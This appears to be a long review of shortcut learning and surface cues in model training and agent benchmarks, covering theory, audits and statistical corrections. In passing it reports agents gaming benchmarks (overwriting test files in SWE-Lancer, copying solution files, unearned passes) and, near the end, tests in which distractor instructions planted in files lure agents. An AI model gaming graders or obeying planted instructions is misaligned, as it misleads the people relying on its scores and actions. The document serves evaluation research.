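Suppose a company trains a model on its past refund decisions. Its policy is to refund anything bought in the previous 30 days, so the intended feature is the number of days between two dates in each request. Most of the approved requests also happen to contain the line "Sent from our app", so the model could learn to look for that line instead of comparing the dates. Replacing the dates with phrases such as "the Tuesday before Easter" makes them harder to compare but leaves the line just as easy to find. If the company instead keeps the dates as they are and buries the line in a long block of technical data, only the line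 becomes harder to use.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains a network's choice of features by two properties. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the right answer in the training data, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. In the paper's terms, a shortcut feature is more available but less predictive than the intended one.

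They also worked out how the two properties combine in a simplified network with one hidden layer. The network relies more on whichever feature has the larger value of

a × μ

where a is the size of the feature's signal in the input, which represents availability, and μ rises with predictivity. For a feature that gives the right answer 90% of the time, μ is 1.28. For one that is right 85% of the time, it is 1.04.

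The table applies this formula to the refund example, with invented values of a. It assumes that the dates predict only 90% of the past decisions, because staff made some exceptions, and that the line predicts 85%.

| Version | Dates | Line | Network relies more on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 × 1.28 = 1.28 | 1.5 × 1.04 = 1.56 | Line |
| Dates half as available | 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 | 1.5 × 1.04 = 1.56 | Line, by a wider margin |
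| Line half as available | 1 × 1.28 = 1.28 | 0.75 × 1.04 = 0.78 | Dates |

Making the intended feature harder to learn strengthens the network's preference for the cue, while making the cue harder to learn switches that preference to the intended feature. The formula relies on several approximations, so the exact point where the preference switches would differ in a real network. A purely linear network does not favor the more available feature in this way.

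### Experiments that vary availability

Hermann and colleagues tested these ideas on synthetic data. Each example had two underlying numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the cue, and the sign of each tended to match the label. They mixed both into a list of 100 numbers and made the cue more available by amplifying its contribution. They then compared the trained network's answers at 900 test points with those of the statistically best classifier. The difference in reliance on the cue, which they call shortcut bias, can range from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the network relies on the cue as much as the best classifier does.

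The bias was 0.53 when the intended feature was right 90% of the time, the cue was right 85% of the time and the cue's signal was 64 times as strong. The bias grew with the number of layers in the network. It also increased in another experiment, where the researchers made the intended feature harder to recover by passing it through more nonlinear steps than the cue. This result is fairly direct evidence against making the intended feature harder to recover.

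They tested the other proposal on photographs by training ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to tell land birds from water birds when the background usually matched the type of bird. Shrinking the visible background, removing patches of it or taking away its color all improved accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background. Shrinking the background meant enlarging the bird, so it also made the intended feature more available.

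In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) had already studied the same competition in language. They measured in bits how hard a feature is to extract. A feature that a model learns quickly and accurately takes fewer bits. In their synthetic task, a small network classified lists of ten numbers. The cue was a 2 anywhere in the list, which took about 400 bits to extract. They tried four intended features.

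| Intended feature | Bits needed to extract it |
|---|---|
| The list contains a 1 | 290 |
| The list begins with a repeated number | 175,740 |
| Two neighboring numbers are the same | 242,200 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 397,640 |

At first, the cue and the intended feature always appeared together in the 200,000 training lists, so nothing indicated which one mattered. The researchers then replaced some lists with counterexamples that contained only the cue. When the intended feature was a 1, replacing 0.1% of the lists was enough for the network to stop making errors. When the intended feature was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept following the cue even after the researchers replaced a large share of the lists.

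People's sense of difficulty would be a poor guide to what is hard for the network. A person can compare the first and last numbers about as quickly as they can look for a 2, but the network needed about a thousand times as many bits for the comparison.

Lovering and colleagues found the same pattern in pretrained language models. They made 20 datasets in which the task was to recognize grammatical sentences. In each, a cue such as sentence length or a particular word usually predicted the answer. The easier the grammatical rule was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples a model needed before it followed the rule. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the rule was easier to extract than the cue, models learned it without any counterexamples. The researchers note that they had not shown that extractability causes a model to use a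 feature.

### What later work adds

These experiments used small networks or models that are now very old. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same bias in GPT-2 after training with rewards. The most extensive test on a more recent language model is *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, an online write-up of experiments on the small open model Qwen3-1.7B.

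In one experiment, a model learned to separate Spanish computer code from English prose, which it could do by language or by type of text. When it then had to classify Spanish prose and English code, it classified them by language. Both differences are obvious to any reader, so how hard each is for people to notice would not have predicted which one the model used.

The write-up covers 1,326 such contests among 37 features. A single strength score for each feature, calculated from the other contests, predicted the winner for 92.4% of pairs. Language and leetspeak (replacing letters with digits) were among the strongest features, and lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually shifted the model towards it, so a designer's third option is to make the intended feature easier to pick up. AI carried out most of the experiments. The author thinks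 it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but would bet that the overall picture is right.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) qualifies the theory. It varied how often a cue matched the label and found that availability was higher when the cue matched more often. The two properties are therefore hard to separate in practice.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained small networks on handwritten digits, with color as the cue. The networks learned the color at the start of training and relied mainly on the digit only later. Adding random noise to the images increased their reliance on color. Making a task harder in general can therefore favor the cue. In this case, the reason is probably that noise obscures a digit's shape more than its color.

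All of this work concerns what a model learns from data that contains both features. Availability may help explain the existing habits of an agent that has not trained on a benchmark, but it doesn't determine what the agent will do on a particular task.

### Training on problems that are hard for the model

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) studies the role of problem difficulty in the kind of training that produces current reasoning models. The researchers gave small math models, including Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, eight attempts at each training problem and classed a problem as hard if every attempt failed. They then trained separate copies on easy, medium and hard problems, rewarding only correct final answers.

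Training on medium-difficulty problems helped most, and training on hard ones helped least. Easy and medium problems together worked better than the full dataset. When the model was trained on one problem at a time, some hard problems improved it and others made it worse than before training.

The training method helps explain why hard problems are risky. It weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of 1. If only one is right, its weight is about 2.6. Rare successes therefore have a large influence, and some of them are lucky. On one geometry problem, the model wrote only the answer, 40, and received the full reward.

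To see what changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Training on hard problems produced 35 new reasoning-related features that appeared only with those problems, compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones. But training on hard problems often weakened existing reasoning features, and it strengthened surface patterns such as filler words, the letters that name points in geometry, and the code for subscripts.

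The 35 new features are not clear evidence of better reasoning. The researchers counted a feature as reasoning-related if it was active mainly on words that often accompany reasoning, and a model can use such words without reasoning well. The surface patterns also don't prove that the model had started to follow cues, because the researchers didn't plant a cue or compare paired versions of the problems.

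They also rewrote the hard problems to make them easier for the model. Each new version states the original answer and asks for one of the numbers from the original question. The table shows accuracy on five math tests.

| Training problems | AMC | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41.0% | 72.2% | 10.0% | 25.4% | 34.8% | 36.7% |
| Hard | 39.8% | 65.0% | 3.3% | 15.8% | 30.7% | 30.9% |
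| Hard, rewritten | 43.4% | 68.4% | 13.3% | 26.5% | 32.7% | 36.9% |

The rewritten problems were about as useful as the full dataset, so the subject matter of the hard problems was not what made them poor training material. The rewriting also produced several questions from each original, which may account for part of the gain. The differences on AIME are especially uncertain because it has only 30 problems.

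"Hard" here means hard for a particular model before training. The study did not measure how hard the problems are for people.

### Easy for people, with fewer cues

WinoGrande, a set of common-sense questions, shows that designers can remove cues without making a task hard for people. It is modeled on an older test in which each question asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large," "it" means the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. By 2019, models were right about 90% of the time on variants of the older test, but some questions contained obvious cues. In a sentence saying that lions ate zebras because "they" are predators, the word "predators" is enough to suggest lions.

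Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, asked crowd workers to write new questions and avoid such associations. Other workers checked the results and rejected about a third. The researchers then removed more questions with an algorithm called AFLite, which works as follows:

1. Train a language model, RoBERTa, on 6,000 of the questions and discard those questions.
2. Use this model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers.
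3. Train 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions, and have each one predict the answers to the rest.
4. Remove up to 500 of the questions that the classifiers most often got right, provided that at least 75% of the predictions were correct.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until fewer than 500 questions qualify for removal.

This procedure, an example of adversarial filtering, removed about three quarters of the questions. One removed question was about a monkey that loved to play with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting. The question looks fine by itself, but across the dataset, positive words such as "exciting" tended to go with the option that the sentence described positively, so a model could choose an answer by matching the tone without understanding the situation.

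People answered 94.0% of the filtered questions correctly. The best models scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how much training data they had. The low scores don't prove that models had relied on cues in the removed questions, because the algorithm removes any question its classifiers can easily answer, including questions that are easy for legitimate reasons.

The gap between people and models later narrowed. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) cites a score of 87.5% for GPT-4. When the researchers reworded the questions to put the missing word at the end, every model they tested did worse. Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%. They found that memorization had little effect on the original scores, so the models may have relied on the original wording. But the rewording also changed how the researchers calculated a model's answer, and all the models they tested are now old. The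 filter could remove only patterns that RoBERTa and a simple classifier could detect, so a stronger model may find others.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Tasks that are easy for people can also contain cues that people never see. ConceptARC is a set of 480 visual puzzles designed to be relatively simple for people. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as text, with an arbitrary digit for each color.

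Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three models to give both the answer to each puzzle and the rule behind it. One puzzle calls for the color in the middle of the grid. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the least common digits and return the second smallest of them. This rule fits the examples and gives the right answer, but it doesn't involve the middle of the grid. In another puzzle, where the solver should remove the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size and then by color number, and removed the first two. This rule also fits the examples, but it gives the wrong answer on the new grid.

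OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles in text form, slightly more than the 73% that people solved as images. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 27% for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. A model may not have used the rule it stated, though the rule and the answer matched in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

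The comparison with people is incomplete because the researchers could not classify the rules behind about 19% of people's correct answers. People also saw colors instead of digits, and they might have used the color numbers if they had seen them. Still, the results show that a puzzle's simplicity for people is a poor guide to whether its text version contains a cue.

With images, which contain no digits, o3's accuracy fell to 29.2%, although it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. It often seems to have understood the puzzle but misread the grid or failed to produce the right output, so its low score on images is not a good measure of how much it had depended on the digits.

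Beger and colleagues did not test newer models. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and tests several newer models on them. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open models tested, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It may have found rules that work only on some grids, or made mistakes in applying the right rule.

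A small network that the researchers trained directly on the puzzles solved 17.6% of the test grids with three examples per puzzle and 77.4% with 24. Weaker cues may explain some of the gain, because more examples rule out more accidental patterns, which lowers a cue's predictivity without making the intended rule harder. But more examples also give the network more to learn from, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with cues.

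### Whether people and models find the same things hard

The evidence so far suggests that designers can't use human difficulty to estimate availability, because different things are hard for people and for models. For example, people classify objects mainly by shape, while many image networks rely on texture and may mistake a hairless cat for an elephant. In the text version of CUE-Mem, people did about equally well on stated and implicit facts, while most memory systems did much worse on the implicit ones.

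In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared difficulty more systematically. Eight people and 17 small open models rated 1,600 summaries of news articles on four traits, such as coherence. The researchers treated a rating task as hard if the ratings differed greatly from what they expected given the summary's overall quality, each rater's strictness and how strictly raters generally judged that trait.

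Across the 6,400 combinations of summary and rated quality, difficulty for people correlated only weakly with difficulty for models (0.145). When the researchers used only expert raters and models with at least 7 billion parameters, the two groups agreed fairly well on which summaries were good (rank correlation 0.688) but much less on which were hard to rate (0.092). Models had more trouble judging whether a summary was consistent with the article, and people had more trouble judging coherence.

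These figures probably understate the true relationship, since difficulty estimates from a few raters are very noisy, and noise lowers correlations. Rating a summary is also very different from acting as an agent. But a designer would need a much stronger relationship to use human difficulty as a substitute for measuring availability.

### The best case for features that people find hard

A more promising argument for features that people find hard is that people can't unknowingly write an easy cue for something they don't recognize themselves. SNLI's crowd workers left cues such as "nobody" because they knew they were writing contradictions. If writers can't tell which answer an item will have, their writing habits can't reveal it.

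This protection comes from the writer not knowing the answer, so the feature doesn't have to be hard. One person can write the items and another can label them, even if the labels are obvious. An expert who writes a very hard question usually knows its answer and may still leave cues.

Many cues also come from how a task is built or formatted rather than from a writer's habits. The digits in ConceptARC came from the way researchers convert grids to text, and ALFWorld's list of allowed actions came from the game software. If a feature is too hard for people to label, the answers have to come from a program, a database or a measurement, any of which can introduce patterns.

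People are also bad at noticing cues visible only across a whole dataset. WinoGrande's writers had instructions to avoid word associations, and other workers checked every question, but the questions still contained the pattern of positive and negative words. Sakaguchi and colleagues conclude that people struggle to write problems without accidentally adding such patterns. But WinoGrande's questions are easy for people, so this doesn't directly test the argument about hard ones.

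The argument is strongest for a feature that is hard for people but easy for models. Writers would be less likely to leave a cue, and a model would be less likely to rely on one. But much of that benefit comes from how easily models can extract the feature, which researchers can measure directly, as Lovering and colleagues did. If the feature is hard for models too, they become more likely to rely on any cue that does get in.

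No published agent study seems to have varied both how hard tasks are for people and whether a cue is present. P2NPCBench comes fairly close, but it varied computational difficulty instead of human difficulty and did not test agents. A proper test would need some tasks that are easy for people and some that are hard, each with and without the same cue. The easy and hard tasks would also have to be about equally difficult for the agent when the cue is absent. Otherwise, a difference in how much the cue helps could be due entirely to how hard the tasks are for the agent.

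## Detecting surface cues and correcting scores for them

An audit for surface cues can start with tests of the benchmark, which take few resources, and move on to tests of the agent, which take more. Researchers first run baselines that shouldn't succeed, then check whether a simple rule predicts the answers, then hold out whole domains. Finally, they edit the cues and see whether the agent's results change.

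### Baselines that should fail

The baselines are scripted references, such as a program that gives empty replies, and systems that see only part of each task. The benchmark's ordinary grader should score them, so that their results are comparable with an agent's. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark built from interactive psychology experiments, includes a script that presses random keys. The script passed some checks too easily, so *CogArena* tightened two, dropped one and replaced another. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of everyday online tasks, tested an agent that sends one fixed reply and uses no tools, and the agent completed none of 397 tasks. This result rules out the fault in τ-bench, where doing nothing passed many of the airline tasks, but it can't rule out a cue that an agent has to act on.

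If a baseline scores well, an agent can pass the benchmark without the intended ability. But a low score doesn't rule out shortcuts, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They copied every item in SNLI, an inference dataset, three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with that label. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can't do better than guessing on this dataset, while one that sees everything can copy the label from the premise.

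The real SNLI has subtler cues of this kind. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and it solved 15% of the items it had previously gotten wrong. In one of these items, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The classifier correctly chose "contradiction" because children in similar training items were smiling at a camera. A partial-input baseline can miss any cue that involves the part of the input it doesn't see.

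### A rule that predicts the answers

The next step is to fit a simple rule to part of the benchmark and test how well it predicts the answers to the rest. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, did this for benchmarks in which a language model, called a judge, reads the log of an agent's failed run and names the step where the agent went wrong. To identify that step properly, the judge should compare steps. For example, if the agent declares a book ready to put away, an earlier step may show that it never found the book.

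One set of 311 logs came from ALFAgent, an agent that plays household text games. The benchmark's makers had caused each failure by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. Xu and Gao trained a word-counting classifier that scores each step without comparing it to the others. It picked the faulty step in all 311 logs, while GPT-4.1 did so in 58.8%. An even simpler rule, choosing the last step with any written reasoning, was right in 310 logs because the agent's written reasoning stops after the faulty step.

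A successful rule can also expose a problem with the labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that only 11.1% of failed runs on τ-bench had a decisive step that could be verified by replaying the run. In most of the others, the label marks the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always chooses the last step is nearly always right.

But a rule's success doesn't prove that the pattern is illegitimate. The words in ALFAgent's faulty steps may state the mistake plainly enough for a careful reader to notice it without reading the other steps. A rule's success also doesn't prove that any particular model uses the pattern. GPT-4.1, for example, would have scored far above 58.8% if it had followed either rule.

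### Holding out whole domains

A rule may work only because the training and test items come from the same sources. To check this, researchers leave out one domain, such as banking or travel, fit the rule to the others, and test it on the one they left out.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, fitted a simple rule to a dataset of agent actions labelled safe or unsafe. When the training and test items came from the same mix of four domains, the rule had an F1 score of .901. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged actions that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe actions that are flagged.) On domains left out of training, its F1 fell to .495. Only 17.3% of the items contained anything that could have been learned from another domain, so its labels were mostly guesses.

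A fall like this shows that the pattern is specific to its domain, so it would be useless in a test from a new domain. The results of such a test are harder to interpret for an agent, because the new domain may be more difficult. The test would also miss a cue that exists in every domain. For example, ALFWorld's list of allowed actions reveals an object's location in unfamiliar rooms as well as familiar ones.

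### Paired edits with a placebo

The first three steps suggest which cues an agent might use, and paired edits test whether it uses them. Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose the items and wrote the edits before running any model on the edited versions, so they couldn't pick the examples that worked best. They ran each version three times because an agent that solves a task half the time will get different results in two identical runs half the time. They also mixed the order of the runs so that a change in the model or its servers during the experiment wouldn't look like an effect of the edit.

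They also included a placebo, an edit that changes only the formatting and should make no difference. The estimated effect of the cue is then:

effect = (result after the cue edit − original result) − (result after the placebo − original result)

Suppose an agent solves 64% of tasks in their original form, 50% without the cue and 61% after the placebo edit. Removing the cue lowers the score by 14 points and the placebo edit lowers it by 3, so the estimated effect of the cue is 11 points. The original score cancels out, but researchers still need it to check whether the placebo edit itself lowered the score.

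A formatting change is a rather weak control for an edit that rewrites whole sentences. A better control would rewrite a similar amount of text but leave the cue in place. Xu and Gao came close to this when they tested whether judges relied on the wording of the faulty step. They paraphrased that step in one version and the step before it in another. Neither change made a significant difference to GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5.

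Another edit filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning, so that the reasoning no longer stopped at the error. GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0. Small open models trained on the benchmark's labels scored nearly 100% on the original logs and lost between 31 and 99 points. The added text alone explains little of the small models' losses, because the word-counting classifier, which can't detect where the reasoning stops, lost only 9.0 points. A cue that barely affects one model can therefore account for nearly all of the score of another model trained on similar data.

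These trained judges rarely chose the new last step, although simply following the cue would have led them to it. Most of their answers became wrong in some other way. Tests should therefore measure both the loss in accuracy and whether answers move with the cue.

A careful paired edit can still miss a cue if the agent can rely on another one, so LOOKOUT, the test of household agents, edits two sources of information separately and together. The edit may also remove something the agent legitimately needs. If the results don't make clear how the agent did the task, its log can help. FORT, for example, recorded how early a search agent came across the answer.

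### Correcting the score

Suppose that 60% of a benchmark's tasks contain a cue, and that an agent solves 90% of those and 40% of the rest. Its overall score is:

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

The 40% score measures the agent's ability without cues only if the two groups of tasks are otherwise alike. If they are, the cue adds 50 points on the tasks that have it, which is 30 points of the overall score. But the groups may well differ. Bug reports that name a function may tend to describe small, easily fixed faults. If the agent would solve 70% of those tasks without the name, its cue-free score is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%. If instead people write more detailed reports for harder bugs, and the agent would solve only 20% of the tasks that name a function without that name, its cue-free score is 28%.

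The direct solution is to remove the cue from the 60% of tasks that have it and run the agent again. If that isn't possible, researchers can compare tasks with and without the cue that are similar in other ways, such as repair size and project size. This corrects only for the differences they measure.

Another option is to score the agent only on the items that a cue-following rule gets wrong. In AFTraj, another benchmark for judges, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads only the current turn each identified 82 of 163 errors. They had only 36 in common, so GPT-4.1 found 46 (56.8%) of the 81 errors that the classifier missed. This suggests that GPT-4.1 does something the classifier can't. The method doesn't work for the ALFAgent logs, because the classifier made no mistakes there.

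The tie between GPT-4.1 and the classifier also depends on the mix of errors. The classifier did better on the 108 errors that researchers had deliberately caused (65.7% against 48.1%), and GPT-4.1 did better on the 55 natural ones (54.5% against 20.0%). With a larger share of natural errors in the benchmark, GPT-4.1 would have scored higher overall. Publishing a separate score for each group lets readers recalculate the total for the mix they expect in practice.

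Researchers can detect plainly invalid shortcuts, such as copying a solution file, by inspecting successful runs. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined 3,810 successful runs and recommends reporting the share of unearned passes, called the integrity gap, beside the score. Inspection works less well for surface cues, because an agent may use one without leaving any sign of it in the log.

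### Testing whether difficulty weakens a cue

To test whether harder tasks make a cue less useful, researchers need easy and hard tasks, each with and without the cue. The table shows invented results.

| Tasks | Success with cue | Success without cue | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 3.9 |
| Hard | 10% | 3% | 7 points | 3.6 |

The cue raises the success rate from 70% to 90% on easy tasks and from about 3% to 10% on hard ones. The gap is almost two thirds smaller on hard tasks, but this doesn't by itself show that they leave less room for cues, because a cue can't add 20 points when the success rate with it is only 10%. The odds ratio is less affected by this limit. Odds are the number of successes per failure, so 90% means odds of 9 and 70% means odds of 2.33. The cue therefore multiplies the odds by 3.9 on easy tasks and by 3.6 on hard ones.

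A logistic regression makes the same comparison. If p is the chance of success, and "cue" and "hard" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × cue + b₂ × hard + b₃ × cue × hard

The last term is the interaction, and its coefficient, b₃, measures how much the cue's effect changes on hard tasks. Here b₃ is about −0.07, which is small compared with the cue's own effect, b₁, of 1.35. If b₃ were zero, the agent would solve 10.7% of the hard tasks with the cue, and the gap would be 7.7 points. So nearly all of the decline from 20 points to 7 is a floor effect. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) calls this "compression", because a constant effect on the log-odds becomes a smaller difference in probability near zero. The same happens near 100%.

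Another reasonable measure, besides the odds ratio, is the share of successes that the cue accounts for. In the invented results, that share is 20 of 90 on easy tasks and 7 of 10 on hard ones. By this measure, the agent's success depends on the cue much more when the tasks are hard.

Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, explain that whether two factors interact often depends on the scale. In one study they discuss, smoking alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, and asbestos exposure alone by 10.2. Together they multiplied it by 43.1, far less than the 221 expected if the effects multiplied, but not significantly different from the 30.9 expected if they added. The researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking, so the additive scale suited their purpose.

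The gap in points shows how much a cue inflates a published benchmark score, and the share of successes shows how far to trust a success on a hard task. The odds ratio is better for judging whether the cue has become less useful. If a cue helps on easy tasks and hurts on hard ones, all three measures show the reversal.

P2NPCBench rewords computing problems, and its results depend on the scale used to compare them. Models lost about a third of their original successes on both the easy and the hard class, but the original wording multiplied the odds of success by about 4.7 on the easy class and 2.2 on the hard class. These ratios are rough because they come from averages over 12 models, and the rewording did more than remove cues.

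Detecting an interaction also takes many runs. If each of the four percentages in the table came from 100 independent runs, the 95% interval for the hard-task odds ratio divided by the easy-task one would stretch from about 0.2 to 4.3. The cue's effect could be 80% smaller on hard tasks than on easy ones, or four times as large. Finding no significant interaction would therefore be almost no evidence that the effect is the same on both.

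Repeated runs of the same task are not independent either, so the analysis has to allow for differences between tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, 2026) fitted logistic models to 30,859 agent runs, with separate terms for the task, the model and the software around it. They advise against methods that treat success rates as normally distributed, which are especially misleading near 0% and 100%. Hua and Lian had only eight tasks, too few to estimate how much tasks vary, so they used a method that estimates the average effect and treats results within each task as correlated.

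Researchers should also decide which tasks are hard before they look at the results. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a success rate measures difficulty only for a particular agent and grader. If researchers use the same runs to sort the tasks and to measure the cue's effect, some tasks will count as hard merely because the agent was unlucky. Using separate runs without the cue to sort the tasks would avoid this.

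### Building benchmarks with fewer cues

Zhu and colleagues compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from common faults in benchmarks. It covers whether a task can be solved only by an agent with the intended ability, whether the grader recognizes success correctly, and whether the benchmark's makers report its limitations. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. In SWE-Lancer, for example, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. Using the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced an overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

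Most of the checklist concerns graders and software, so a benchmark could satisfy nearly all of it and still have function names in its bug reports. The checklist's advice to look for agents that succeed only on difficult tasks is one of the few items that might reveal them.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, urge benchmark designers to hold out some test material, preferably in secret. The more general the ability a benchmark claims to measure, the more the held-out material should differ from what developers can see. In their review of 17 agent benchmarks, they gave credit for a suitable hold-out even if the benchmark's makers had only announced plans for one.

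| What the benchmark is meant to cover | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable hold-out |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | Examples from different conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Seven of the 17 benchmarks had no held-out tasks and no plan to add them. WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, had no held-out tasks. The agent that led its rankings at the time, with a score of 35.8%, had built-in procedures for particular tasks. To open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, it added a fixed ending to the web address, a method that would stop working if the site changed its addresses.

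Designers can also search for cues by training a model on their own test set, as Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They studied questions about images and videos, not agent tasks. They split each test set into five parts, trained a text-only model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each part. Training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding, and by 13.1 on CV-Bench. One cue in VSI-Bench is that the answer to over half of the counting questions is "2".

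On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, training made almost no difference, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. It probably relied on general knowledge, which this method isn't designed to detect. The method may also be harder to use on agent benchmarks, which often have only a few hundred tasks, while VSI-Bench has over 5,000 questions.

Brown and colleagues then removed the 54% of VSI-Bench questions that were easiest to guess. A video model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video, but only from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. Removing the same number of questions at random did not widen the gap between the two scores. But the filter removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the new benchmark covers a different mix of skills. Removing questions can also create new patterns, so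 designers need to repeat the audit.

### Whether a test without cues is realistic

Real work contains cues too, and an agent that ignored the function names in bug reports would be worse at its job. A benchmark without cues might therefore underestimate how useful an agent would be.

Whether surface cues are a problem depends on how the score is used. If it is used to predict how many ordinary bug reports an agent can handle, the tasks should contain cues about as often as they occur in practice. The cues should be removed if the score is cited as evidence that the agent can reason about unfamiliar code. A benchmark with both versions of each task can report both scores.

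Removing cues can also make a test more realistic. For example, Kim and colleagues found that real requests to coding agents usually contain much less detail than benchmark tasks. Similarly, an agent in a real kitchen wouldn't get a list of allowed actions that reveals where the bowl is.

Another approach is to keep useful cues but penalize agents that follow every suggestion. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) adapted 89 tasks that agents do on a computer's command line. They removed necessary information from each instruction and put it somewhere the agent would probably look, such as a comment in a file. They placed a distractor beside it, which was an unrelated request such as creating a marker file. The moved information is not a surface cue in the usual sense, because the agent needs it to do the task.

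The researchers measured how often agents solved the task after seeing the cue and how often they ignored the distractor. The first rate counts only tasks the agents could solve with the full instruction. Multiplying the two rates gives a score that is low both for an agent that follows everything and for one that follows nothing. GPT-5.5 scored 85% on using cues but 27% on ignoring distractors, for a combined score of 23%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 77% and 94%, for a combined score of 72%. Both models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

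Mavali and colleagues also tested six defenses designed to stop agents from obeying instructions they come across while working. The defenses that made agents ignore more distractors often made them ignore the necessary cues too.
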